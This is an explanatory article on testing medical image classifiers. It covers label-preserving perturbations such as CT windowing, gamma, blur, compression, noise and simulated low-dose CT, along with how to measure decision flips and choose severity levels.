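# Testing medical image classifiers with fixed, label-preserving image perturbations

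## Medical images, classifier decisions and label flips

A medical image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a clinical image (such as a chest radiograph, a CT slice or a photograph of a mole) and returns a score for one or more diagnoses. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of images for which experts have already settled the diagnosis. Another kind of test requires less expert input. The tester alters each image slightly, in a way that would not change a radiologist's or dermatologist's reading, runs the classifier on the original and the altered copies, and records each image on which the decision changes. This change is called a label flip, or flip.

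### From logits to a decision

The last layer of a classifier produces numbers called logits, one for each class or finding. A logit can take any value, so software converts the logits to numbers between 0 and 1. For mutually exclusive diagnoses, such as the grades of an eye disease, the usual conversion is the softmax function. It gives class j a probability of exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k, where z_j is the logit of class j. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, as in Kalita and Singh's *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

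A chest radiograph can show several findings at once, so the classes are not mutually exclusive. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) trained chest X-ray models on 14 labels, treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Such a model passes each logit z through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the 14 results need not add up to 1.

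The confidence scores that people call probabilities can overstate a classifier's accuracy. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) examined a calibrated melanoma classifier. Its confidence implied 90.7% accuracy on a set of teledermatology images, but it was right on 77.2% of them.

Turning a classifier's score into a decision requires an operating point, the threshold above which the output counts as positive. The common software default of 0.5 has no clinical basis. Young and colleagues instead chose thresholds at which their model caught about the same share of melanomas as dermatologists did. These thresholds were 20.9% for the teledermatology images and 31.0% for a benchmark of close-up skin images. A lesion with a score of 25% would be classified as a melanoma at the first threshold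 and as a harmless mole at the second, so the number of flips depends on the operating point. The margin is the distance from the score to the point where the decision would change. For several competing classes, Kalita and Singh measure it as the gap between the two largest logits.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular summary of a classifier, does not depend on the operating point. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so only the order of the scores matters. If an image change lowered every score by 0.1, the AUC would stay the same, but every image that had scored less than 0.1 above the threshold would turn negative. Islam and colleagues saw a similar pattern. In most of their tests, the AUC held steady, but the true and false positive rates shifted at the same threshold.

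### What the stored numbers mean

Hospitals store most of their images in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a standard that covers the file format and the header fields describing the pixels. The meaning of a pixel value depends on the kind of image.

In computed tomography (CT) it has a physical meaning. The Hounsfield scale expresses how strongly a material absorbs X-rays, with water at 0 and air at −1000 Hounsfield units (HU). Under DICOM (2026) each CT pixel occupies 16 bits, of which 12 to 16 carry data, and the header supplies a slope and an intercept:

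HU = slope × stored value + intercept

A sample header in the *DICOM* documentation for ITK, a software library for medical images, has 12 stored bits, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1000. Twelve bits allow values from 0 to 4095, so the file can cover −1000 to 3095 HU. A pixel stored as 1040 represents 40 HU, which is in the range of soft tissue. According to Kitware's *DICOM Rescale Intercept / Rescale Slope and ITK*, negative intercepts are common because CT files often hold unsigned integers, which cannot go below zero.

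Digital radiographs have no such scale. Detectors commonly deliver 12 to 16 bits per pixel, though DICOM (2024) permits anything from 6 to 16. The values may follow the intensity of the X-ray beam or its logarithm, a higher value may mean more X-rays or fewer, and the header gives the units as "unspecified". The machine may also have processed the picture before sending it, and the standard lists gamma correction as one example. The range of values is so wide that a viewer needs a display transformation to make the picture readable, according to the explanatory part of DICOM (2026). This is often a window, defined by a centre and a width, which sets the range of values to spread between black and white.

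Intensities in conventional magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) depend on the hardware settings as well as the tissue, so they have no specific physical meaning. *Intensity standardization methods in magnetic resonance imaging of head and neck cancer* describes this as a fundamental problem for quantitative work. Intensities can differ even between images from the same scanner. *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications* shows such a case, in which a similar slice from two patients has totally different values.

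Dermoscopy, which photographs the skin through an illuminated magnifier, produces ordinary colour images. The dermoscope and camera in *Automatic Segmentation of Dermoscopic Images by Iterative Classification* recorded 8 bits (256 levels) for each of the red, green and blue channels. The recorded colours vary with the camera. *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* reports the largest colour errors in smartphone cameras and noticeable errors even in a professional dermatoscope camera.

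The network usually receives a reduced version of all this. Software may map a CT window linearly onto the range 0 to 255, which discards every difference between values outside the window. It also shrinks the image. For example, the chest X-ray and melanoma models in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) received images of 224 × 224 pixels. The stored file, the image on the radiologist's screen and the network's input array therefore differ, and a tester has to know which of them a given change affects.

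### One radiograph, two decisions

In an invented example, a chest radiograph shows a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the classifier's operating point for effusion is 0.50. On the stored image, the logit is 0.24 and the score is 0.56, so the decision is positive. The tester then applies a mild gamma adjustment, which shifts the mid-greys but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. A radiologist still sees the effusion easily, but the logit drops to −0.16 and the score to 0.46, so the decision becomes negative. This example includes everything that the test's vocabulary has to cover.

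| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation family | One kind of image change, with a parameter that sets its strength | Gamma adjustment, with gamma as the parameter |
| Severity level | A step on a fixed scale of parameter values within a family | Gamma 1.2, the second step on a scale of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 |
| Variant | One test image after one transformation at one parameter value | This radiograph at gamma 1.2 |
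| Label-preserving | Leaving the correct diagnosis unchanged and still readable by a qualified reader | The radiologist still sees the effusion |
| Flip | A difference between the decision on a variant and the decision on the unperturbed image | Positive at 0.56, negative at 0.46 |

A label-preserving perturbation must leave the correct diagnosis unchanged and still readable from the image. If a blur is strong enough to hide an effusion, the patient still has it, but nobody can see it in the image, so missing it would hardly be a fault in the classifier. A gamma adjustment is deterministic, so the same radiograph at the same setting always gives the same variant. Added noise is deterministic only if the tester fixes the random draw.

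A flip is a change in the classifier's decision. A fall in score from 0.98 to 0.55 would not count, even though it is far larger than the one in the example, because the decision would stay the same. Changes between negative and positive count in either direction. When classes compete, a flip is a change in the top class. A classifier that reports 14 separate findings has a threshold for each, so each finding can flip independently.

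### Why a flip needs no new label

If the diagnosis is the same in both versions of a radiograph, a classifier that answers "effusion" for one and "no effusion" for the other is wrong about exactly one of them. With three or more classes, two different answers mean that at least one is wrong, and perhaps both. The tester can therefore detect an error without knowing which answer is wrong.

Software engineers call this reasoning metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in a 1998 report, which they later put online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The method does not require a test oracle, an independent way of knowing the correct output. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) illustrates the idea with the sine function. Since sin(x) equals sin(π − x), a program that returns different values for the two contains an error, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value.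 *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out that ground-truth labels come from expensive manual annotation, and avoiding that expense is largely why the method is attractive for image software. *TestifAI* (2026) also treats image perturbations as metamorphic relations, but it still needs labels because its robustness score is the share of images on which the model stays correct.

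Experts still have to confirm that a setting such as gamma 1.2 leaves effusions readable. But they can judge the setting on a sample of images, so they do not have to diagnose every variant again.

If a classifier's decision flips under a label-preserving change, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong, but an absence of flips doesn't show that the predictions are correct. A program that answered "no effusion" to every radiograph would never flip. Kalita and Singh describe accuracy as agreement with the true label and consistency as the model's agreement with itself. In their experiments, models trained on a retinal imaging task made many wrong predictions that did not change under perturbation. A flip can also correct an error. Young and colleagues separately counted lesions that their model had misjudged in the original photograph but got right in an altered one.

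### Stability, accuracy elsewhere and resistance to attack

The word "robustness" covers at least three questions, and evidence on one of them settles little about the others.

A hospital about to buy a classifier wants to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own patients. Their images differ from the training data in many ways at once, including the scanners used, the mix of diseases, the patients' ages and the staff's habits. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined one such difference by testing ten retinal-image models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models differed only in their random starting values for the final stage of training, yet their AUCs spread more widely on the new camera (287 images) than on the standard test set (3,712 images).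 Altering old images cannot replace a study like this, which requires labelled images from the new source.

A deliberate attacker poses a different problem, because the attacker uses the model itself to compute the tiny pattern of pixel changes that does the most damage. When Xu and colleagues attacked a melanoma classifier this way, changing no pixel value by more than 4 out of 255, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to zero. Adjusting a monitor or replacing a camera won't produce such a pattern by chance, so the result is a poor guide to how the classifier behaves in routine use.

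Flip testing checks whether a classifier's decision stays the same under the changes of window, brightness, colour or focus that occur in clinics without anyone intending harm. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) formally distinguish this kind of stability from adversarial robustness. For a classifier f, an image x and its true label y, adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y when an attacker picks the small change δ. Perturbation robustness is the average probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), where ε is a small change chosen without regard to the classifier. The second measure uses an average instead of the worst case and does not involve the true label y.

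### Origins

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built the two benchmarks that most later tests derive from, both using ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs for object recognition. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severity levels each, and measures the error rate. ImageNet-P applies ten kinds of milder perturbation in sequences of more than 30 frames, such as a picture sliding sideways one pixel at a time. It measures how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next (for noise, from the clean image to each noisy copy). They called this frequency the "Flip Probability" and divided it by the corresponding figure for AlexNet, an older network, to get the "Flip Rate". "Flip rate" can also mean simply the share of images that flip under one family of perturbations at one severity level, with no reference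 network, so comparing published figures requires checking which measure each paper reports.

Work by D'Amour and colleagues supports making such tests routine. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test set but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the standard images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, a difference between models that the ordinary test did not reveal. A flip test is an example of one of the remedies they discussed, "contrastive evaluations", in which the tester groups an image with its transformed versions and, where the transformations should preserve the label, looks for disagreement within the group.

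Researchers began applying the method to medical images in about 2021. Young and colleagues rotated and flipped images of skin lesions and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes altered the decisions of models that had matched dermatologists on the usual measures. Xu and colleagues applied the ImageNet-P design to skin, retinal and chest X-ray images, using 14 perturbation types at five severity levels and measuring flip probability. They kept snow as a perturbation, although it does not occur in X-ray images. Two years later, Islam and colleagues used only gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur, at six severity levels, because they considered these directly related to how X-ray and skin images are produced. They advised testers to choose perturbations that suit the application.

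## Window, gamma and other transformations, with their formulas

A perturbation family belongs in a flip test if it imitates a difference that occurs between real images and leaves the finding readable. Whether it does both depends largely on its formula, which determines which grey levels change and which become the same. Except for windowing, the formulas below assume pixel values already scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

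### Windowing

For a centre c and a width w, windowing maps a value x to

y = (x − c) / w + 0.5

and then clips the result, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Only values between c − w/2 and c + w/2 remain as shades of grey.

DICOM calls this function LINEAR_EXACT. If the header of an image names no function, the standard prescribes a slightly different one, LINEAR:

y = (x − (c − 0.5)) / (w − 1) + 0.5

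The small corrections make whole-number settings fit whole-number pixel values, so that a centre of 2048 and a width of 4096 cover exactly 0 to 4095. A common brain window for head CT has a centre of 40 and a width of 80. At 60 HU, LINEAR_EXACT gives 0.75 and LINEAR gives 0.759, or 191 and 194 on an 8-bit scale. The difference is too small to see on a screen, but a tester who mixes the two functions changes the image before applying any perturbation. A third function, SIGMOID, is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − c)/w)). It gives 0.73 at 60 HU and approaches white without reaching it.

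The table applies LINEAR_EXACT to four values from a head CT, first with the brain window and then with two variants.

| Voxel | Centre 40, width 80 | Centre 50, width 80 | Centre 40, width 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue, 35 HU | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Fresh blood, 60 HU | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Denser blood, 75 HU | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Calcification, 100 HU | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the centre to 50 darkens the brain and the blood, but all four values stay distinct. Narrowing the window to 60 makes everything above 70 HU white, so the denser blood and the calcification look the same.

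That distinction matters because a bleed is an emergency and a calcification usually isn't. According to *Virtual non-calcium dual-energy CT*, fresh blood usually measures 50–65 HU and calcifications 70–200 HU. Radiologists conventionally call anything above 100 HU a calcification, but this rule can fail for lesions below that value. *Computed Tomographic Pattern of Physiological Intracranial Calcifications* puts acute haemorrhage at 60–90 HU. When in doubt, its researchers measured the HU value or switched to a bone window, which a reader with only the narrowed picture cannot do. Shape and position may still distinguish the two, but a tester should not assume that this variant is label-preserving for a haemorrhage classifier. Even the original window shows blood at 85 HU and calcification at 100 HU as equally white.

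Clipping is irreversible, so the order of operations matters. In *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT*, Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of changing brightness and contrast after clipping. Suppose a tester imitates moving the window centre from 40 to 50 by subtracting 0.125 from an already windowed image. Brain tissue and blood up to 80 HU get the correct values. But skull bone at 1000 HU, which any brain window shows as white, drops to 0.875 and turns light grey. A voxel at 85 HU also becomes 0.875, although the true window would give 0.94.

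Narrowing the window can be reproduced exactly on the clipped picture. Going from width 80 to width 60 stretches the greys around 0.5 by a factor of 80/60, or about 1.33, and clips them again. Widening cannot be reproduced this way because it requires values that clipping removed. A tester should therefore start from the HU values whenever the files still contain them.

### Whose window reaches the model

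When a radiologist changes the window, the display changes but the stored pixel values don't. DICOM expects viewing software to apply the window given in the header unless the user or a display preset overrides it. A classifier that reads the stored values and applies its own built-in window receives the same input whatever the radiologist chose. Other classifiers may not use a window. *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications* notes that windowing compensates for a limit of the human eye, and that a model trained on 16-bit images doesn't need it.

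For such a classifier, a window test measures the effect of preprocessing differences, which are common enough to be worth testing. The haemorrhage model in *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* receives three windows as three channels of one image: brain (centre 40, width 80), subdural (80, 200) and soft tissue (40, 380). *HU to RGB transformation with automatic windows selection for intracranial hemorrhage classification* lists a subdural window of the same width centred on 100. Blood at 60 HU becomes 0.40 in the first subdural window and 0.30 in the second. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* confirms that no universal standard exists.

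Image files exported in ordinary picture formats are even riskier, because someone else has already chosen the window. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) first tried an outside stroke dataset as pre-windowed PNG files. The intensities were incompatible with their HU-based processing, so they discarded that attempt and used the original DICOM files instead.

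Information clipped in one channel may remain in another. If the tester narrows only the brain window of the three-channel model to a width of 60, blood at 75 HU and calcification at 100 HU both become 1 in that channel, but they are still 0.48 and 0.60 in the subdural channel. A check of whether the variant is label-preserving should therefore cover all three channels.

If testers can't change the built-in window, as in a commercial product, they can subtract 10 HU from every voxel of the input, which has the same effect as raising the window centre by 10 HU. Østmo and colleagues accept such shifts on raw values, because measurements vary between scans, protocols and patients, and object only to shifts made after clipping. A model that normalises each image may still cancel the shift.

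### Gamma

Gamma adjustment raises every value to a power g:

y = x^g

A dark grey of 0.25 becomes 0.33 at g = 0.8 and 0.18 at g = 1.25, so powers below 1 brighten and powers above 1 darken. The two settings undo each other:

(x^0.8)^1.25 = x^(0.8 × 1.25) = x^1 = x

They are therefore equal steps in opposite directions. Each changes a pixel's value by at most 0.08, or 21 levels on an 8-bit scale. The more obvious pair, 0.8 and 1.2, is uneven because its product is 0.96, not 1.

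The reversal is only approximate on 8-bit files. At g = 1.25, levels 2, 3 and 4 all round to 1, and applying g = 0.8 afterwards cannot separate them. A tester who wants several gamma variants should compute each from the original image, not from another variant.

Three details can silently change what a gamma setting means:

- Some image software uses 1/g as the exponent, so a setting of 1.25 brightens the picture. A test report should state the formula along with the number.
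- Some radiographs are stored with low values as white. Applying g = 0.8 to the inverted values turns a displayed grey of 0.25 into 0.21, which is darker when the tester meant it to be brighter.
- CT values can be negative, and a negative number has no real 0.8th power. The tester has to window the slice first, and the chosen window then decides which tissues the gamma change affects most.

A gamma change imitates differences in how software converts measured X-rays into greys. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), a benchmark of corrupted medical images covering nine types of imaging, applies gamma changes only to its X-ray and CT datasets, because both kinds of image often undergo gamma correction. The imitation is rough for radiographs. The explanatory part of DICOM describes a film-like tone curve with a flat "toe" at one end, a straight middle and a flat "shoulder" at the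 other. Gamma is a power curve, which bends in only one direction and cannot reproduce both ends, so the SIGMOID function is a better choice for imitating a film-like display.

Gamma keeps brighter tissue brighter and, unlike a window, does not clip, but it can still hide a finding by reducing the contrast between similar greys. Contrast between neighbouring greys changes by a factor of g × x^(g − 1). For g = 1.25 in a very dark area with x = 0.05, the factor is 0.59, so a faint edge loses 41% of its contrast. The edge of a collapsed lung on a chest radiograph is a thin line in a dark area like this. At g = 0.8, bright areas lose contrast instead, by 18% at x = 0.9.

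### Brightness and contrast

Brightness usually means multiplication, y = b × x, and sometimes addition, y = x + b. Contrast stretches the values around a middle grey m:

y = a × (x − m) + m

Here m is either 0.5 or the average of the image, depending on the software. Both operations end in clipping. Kalita and Singh used a factor of 1.1 for each. With that factor, the brightness change turns everything above 0.91 white, and the contrast change, taken around 0.5, turns everything above 0.95 white and everything below 0.05 black. A finding in the brightest part of the image can disappear even though the whole image looks almost the same.

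These changes correspond to differences in lighting and exposure in skin and retinal photographs, and to differences in detector settings and processing in radiography. For CT, shifting the window has the same effect without turning bone grey.

Colour images allow changes to hue, saturation and individual channels, such as R′ = r × R for red. These changes do not apply to CT, which has a single channel. In dermoscopy they risk changing the correct label, because colour is part of the diagnosis. Blue-grey areas and a mixture of several colours both raise suspicion of melanoma, and a hue shift can turn brown pigment blue-grey. Di Salvo and colleagues vary saturation in pathology and blood-cell images but not in dermoscopy. A colour test is legitimate if its changes are no larger than the differences between actual cameras.

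### Blur and compression

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A neighbour at a distance of u columns and v rows gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(u² + v²) / (2σ²))

and the weights add up to 1. The parameter σ, measured in pixels, sets the strength. Blur stands for poor focus, for movement and, in CT, for the choice of reconstruction kernel, the filter that makes a slice smoother or sharper. Kernels affect real products. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, the choice of kernel changed how sensitively an AI reader picked out scans with a nodule that needed follow-up, but not its specificity.

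Blur reduces the contrast of small findings most. A microcalcification one pixel wide in a mammogram keeps 62% of its contrast with the background after a 3 × 3 blur at σ = 0.5, the setting in Kalita and Singh, and 16% at σ = 1 with a large enough kernel. A hairline fracture one pixel wide keeps more, 79% and 40%, because blur along the line has no effect. A large pleural effusion would hardly change at either setting. Blur is therefore unsafe when the diagnosis depends on a fine line or speck, unless readers have confirmed that the finding is still visible after blurring.

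JPEG compression also attacks fine detail. The encoder divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength F of each pattern by a number Q from a table and rounds the result, so the decoder recovers

F′ = Q × round(F / Q)

At JPEG quality 75, the usual table for greyscale detail has Q = 8 for the average brightness of a block and Q = 50 for the finest pattern. The finest pattern therefore rounds to zero and vanishes if its strength is 20. Teledermatology images often go through JPEG compression, as do radiographs exported for a presentation or a public dataset. Compression carries the same danger as blur and also adds false edges at the borders of the blocks.

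### Rotation and mirroring

A rotation by an angle θ moves the point (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

(u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ)

After a rotation, the new positions rarely coincide with pixels, so the software has to interpolate. It also has to fill the empty corners. Small rotations imitate a patient who lies or stands slightly askew, but they can push a finding near the edge out of the picture.

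A small rotation may leave a low-resolution image unchanged. Kalita and Singh rotated retinal scans of 28 × 28 pixels by 2° and found that every image stayed the same. The outermost pixels lie 13.5 pixels from the centre along each axis, so the rotation shifts them by less than half a pixel along either axis, and the nearest-neighbour method they used gives every pixel its old value. The rotation was therefore a no-op, a perturbation that leaves the input unchanged. Counting it as a passed test would have made the classifiers look more stable than they were.

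Mirroring replaces column j of an image with the column equally far from the opposite edge. It does not change the correct label for most skin lesions, and Young and colleagues used it on them. But a mirrored chest radiograph shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a rare anatomical condition. If the classifier's labels include a side, as in "left-sided effusion", mirroring changes the correct answer, so a changed prediction does not count as a flip in this test.

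### Noise

The simplest form of noise adds an independent random number to each pixel:

y = x + σ × n

where n comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The meaning of σ depends on the window. A σ of 0.01 equals 0.8 HU in a brain window 80 HU wide, but 14 HU in a lung window 1400 HU wide.

X-ray noise comes partly from the limited number of photons, so it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Ghosal and colleagues applied it directly to head CT slices:

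y = Poisson(λ × x) / λ

They used λ = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40, with lower values giving more noise, and fixed the random seeds. They stress that λ is not a radiation dose. At λ = 1 the Poisson draw gives only whole numbers, so after clipping every pixel is either black or white. Even λ = 40 adds strong noise, because they divided each slice by its brightest value, usually bone. If the brightest bone in a slice measures 1500 HU, then at λ = 40 brain tissue at 35 HU gets noise with a standard deviation of about 36 HU, whereas an early stroke may darken the tissue by only a few HU. Averaging over the lesion's many pixels may still reveal it, but a tester would need readers to confirm that it is still visible before calling a changed decision a flip.

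A severity level in one family has no natural counterpart in another, and choosing settings that change the pixels by the same total amount does not make the families comparable. On Kalita and Singh's retinal scans, the brightness change moved the images by an average distance of 8.3 (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) and flipped 3.7% of predictions, while noise with σ = 0.01 moved them by only 2.6 and flipped 21.9%.

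### Families for each type of image

Benchmarks differ in how far they adapt the perturbations to the type of image. MediMeta-C, as described in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026), applies the same seven corruptions to microscopy, mammography, chest radiographs and two kinds of retinal image. They include zoom blur, the streaks that appear when a photographer zooms during an exposure. An X-ray detector has no zoom lens, so a prediction that changes under zoom blur is weak evidence about clinical use. Di Salvo and colleagues' list is a better starting point because they chose the corruptions for each dataset from the literature on its artefacts.

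The table's middle column lists their choices, except JPEG compression and pixelation, which they applied to everything. The last column adds restrictions based on how readers make each diagnosis.

| Image type | Corruptions in *MedMNIST-C* | Adjustments for a flip test |
|---|---|---|
| Chest radiograph | Brightness, contrast, gamma, Gaussian blur, four kinds of noise | Add small rotations; do not mirror; omit blur if thin lines decide the diagnosis |
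| Abdominal CT | Same as chest radiograph | Change the window on HU values instead of brightness and contrast; simulate noise physically |
| Dermoscopy | Brightness, contrast, three kinds of blur, four kinds of noise, dark corners, overlaid characters | Rotate and mirror freely; keep colour shifts within camera differences |
| Retinal photograph | Reduced brightness and contrast, defocus and motion blur, Gaussian and speckle noise | Limit blur and compression, which can erase the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark early diabetic disease |
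| Retinal cross-section (OCT) | Reduced contrast, defocus and motion blur, speckle noise | Keep rotations small |
| Breast ultrasound | Brightness, reduced contrast, motion blur, speckle noise | Do not turn upside down, because shadows beneath a lump help to identify it |
| Pathology slide | Brightness, contrast, saturation, defocus and motion blur, stain deposits, bubbles | Rotate and mirror freely; keep the stains recognisable |
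| Mammogram | Not included | Omit blur and strong compression if microcalcifications can decide the diagnosis |

Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor close to 1. It suits ultrasound and OCT, where scattered waves produce a similar grain.

### Physically modelled CT degradation

Changing the window of a CT slice reproduces exactly what viewing or preprocessing software does, whereas adding noise to a finished slice does not reproduce the noise from a scanner. The scanner measures how much X-ray beams weaken as they cross the body from many angles, and software reconstructs the slice from these measurements, together called a sinogram. An error in one measurement spreads along the path of the beam, so real noise has a texture and often forms streaks.

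Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, therefore simulate the scan itself. Their method needs only the finished images and works as follows:

1. Convert each HU value to an attenuation, μ = 0.18 × (1 + HU/1000) per centimetre, where 0.18 is the value for water.
2. Remove the existing noise with a smoothing filter that preserves edges.
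3. Compute the sinogram that a simulated scanner would record. Each entry p is the total attenuation along one beam.
4. Add noise to the sinogram and reconstruct the slice.

Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, give a usable formula for the noise:

p_low = ln( I₀ / (Poisson(I₀ × exp(−p)) + e) )

I₀ is the number of photons that set out along the beam, and e is normally distributed electronic noise. (Highton and colleagues print this step as a plain sum of the sinogram, a photon count and electronic noise, which mixes units, so the logarithmic form is the one to implement.)

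Under this formula, the random error grows with the length of the beam's path through the body, so uniform noise is a poor substitute. With I₀ = 2.5 million, the value that Highton and colleagues fitted to one chest scan, about 413,000 photons remain after 10 cm of water, and the random error is 0.16%. After 30 cm only about 11,300 remain and the error is 0.94%, six times as large. Beams that cross the shoulders or the pelvis lengthwise are therefore much noisier than the rest. If the tester lowers the dose to a tenth, the error on the 30 cm path rises to about 3%.

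To match a hospital's scanner, the method searches for the settings that best reproduce the noise texture in the hospital's images. It then lowers I₀ until the noise reaches a chosen standard deviation in HU, which can serve as the severity level. To simulate metal implants, it inserts a steel-like cylinder of 20,000 HU into the spine, and the simulation then produces the streaks. To simulate movement, it tilts all slices beyond a certain point. This models a single change of position between slices, but not breathing or a heartbeat while a slice is being acquired.

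Highton and colleagues tested models that outline organs or locate nodules, so their results do not give flip rates for classifiers, but one comparison is relevant to windowing. A liver model with a narrow window of −60 to 160 HU outlined the liver better on clean scans than the same design without a window, with an overlap score of 0.91 against 0.81. However, its performance fell more under noise, with a degradation score of 0.22 against 0.12. A noise standard deviation of 50 HU is almost a quarter of the window's 220 HU width. Even if a closed product hides such a window, the buyer can measure its effect by adding noise to scans.

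A physical model does not guarantee realistic images. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of imitating low-dose chest CT using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features. Unaltered standard-dose scans scored 1.15 against real low-dose scans. Scans with simple sinogram noise scored 4.07, and scans from a network trained to imitate a validated physical simulation scored 4.67, so by this measure both were less realistic than the unaltered scans. A generative network trained on real low-dose scans scored 0.17, but the comparison favours it because Liu and colleagues used the same score to choose its final version. Such a network may also remove or add a nodule, which makes it a risky source of label-preserving variants.

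Realistic noise can hide the finding too. *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes* (Bloom, Mathai and colleagues, 2025) used a validated tool to simulate scans at 75%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the full dose. In the example shown at 10%, two enlarged lymph nodes remain visible but two smaller ones do not show clearly. At 5%, a model trained only on full-dose scans missed about 40% of all nodes, compared with 16% at full dose. The correct answers came from the full-dose scans, so nodes hidden by the noise counted as misses. A flip test would have to exclude such cases.

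Noise affects classifiers of radiographs less, at least at the image sizes that networks usually receive. In *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated low-dose noise had a minimal effect on the AUC of chest X-ray models, although the change was statistically significant in 6 of 28 cases. The noise was hard to see at low resolution. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and averaging blocks of 10 × 10 pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a tenth. Individual decisions may still have changed, because predictions can flip at a fixed threshold with little change in the AUC.

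Testers can sometimes use existing reduced-dose scans instead of building a simulator. *RIQE* (2026) describes a public collection that pairs scans of 100 patients with reduced-dose versions, at 10% of the routine dose for the chest and 25% for the abdomen. The providers inserted noise into the original scanner measurements and reconstructed the slices at the same positions with the same settings, so each pair differs only in noise. Hospitals that keep their raw measurements can make more versions themselves. For *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, researchers reconstructed 100 chest scans at three dose levels with three kernels each. With nine fixed versions of each scan, testers can measure the effects of noise and sharpness separately.

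## Setting severity levels and checking that the diagnosis survives

The tester has to choose how strong each perturbation should be, because its formula doesn't determine that. A gamma of 1.01 changes a radiograph too little to test much, and a gamma of 5 turns most of it black. To choose sensible values in between, the tester needs to know how much real images vary in the property being changed and how strong the change can be before a qualified reader can no longer see the finding.

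### From measured variation to levels

The first step is to measure the variation the classifier will encounter in use. For a window family, the tester can collect the centres and widths from the DICOM headers of several sites. JPEG files contain the table of divisors used for compression, so the tester can see how strongly each source compresses its images. Grey tones are harder to compare because patients also differ between sites. Radiographs from a ward where many patients have fluid in their lungs will be whiter than those from a screening clinic, even if both use the same machine. The cleanest comparison is to process the same raw exposure with each site's settings.

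In an invented example, a hospital group does this and finds that a grey of 0.50 at the reference site becomes 0.34 at the darkest site and 0.64 at the brightest. Since gamma adjustment is y = x^g, the exponent that turns x into y is

g = ln y / ln x

This gives an exponent of 1.56 for the darkest site and 0.64 for the brightest. The most severe levels belong at these two values, with the milder levels between them. With dozens of sites, the 5th and 95th percentiles make better limits than the extremes, which may come from a misconfigured machine. The tester should also repeat the calculation for a few other greys. If a site's exponent changes from one grey to another, the sites do not differ by a gamma curve, and another family of perturbations would imitate them better.

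Gamma levels should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each value is the previous one multiplied by the same ratio. With a ratio of 1.25, two steps up from 1 give 1.25² = 1.56 and two steps down give 0.80² = 0.64, which are the edges in the example.

| Level | Gamma | Grey 0.25 becomes | Grey 0.50 becomes | Contrast near grey 0.05 (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.88 |
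| −1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| +1 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| +2 | 1.56 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The scale 0.50, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.50 has equal steps but changes brightness unevenly. Its brightest setting raises a grey of 0.50 by 0.21, while its darkest lowers it by only 0.15. If a classifier changed its diagnosis more often on the brighter variants, the tester couldn't tell whether the cause was the brightening or the larger change.

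The signs distinguish the two directions. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines brain tumours on MRI, used gammas of 0.8 and 1.25 and treated them as separate categories because neither is a stronger version of the other. Di Salvo and colleagues count increased and decreased brightness as two different corruptions for the same reason.

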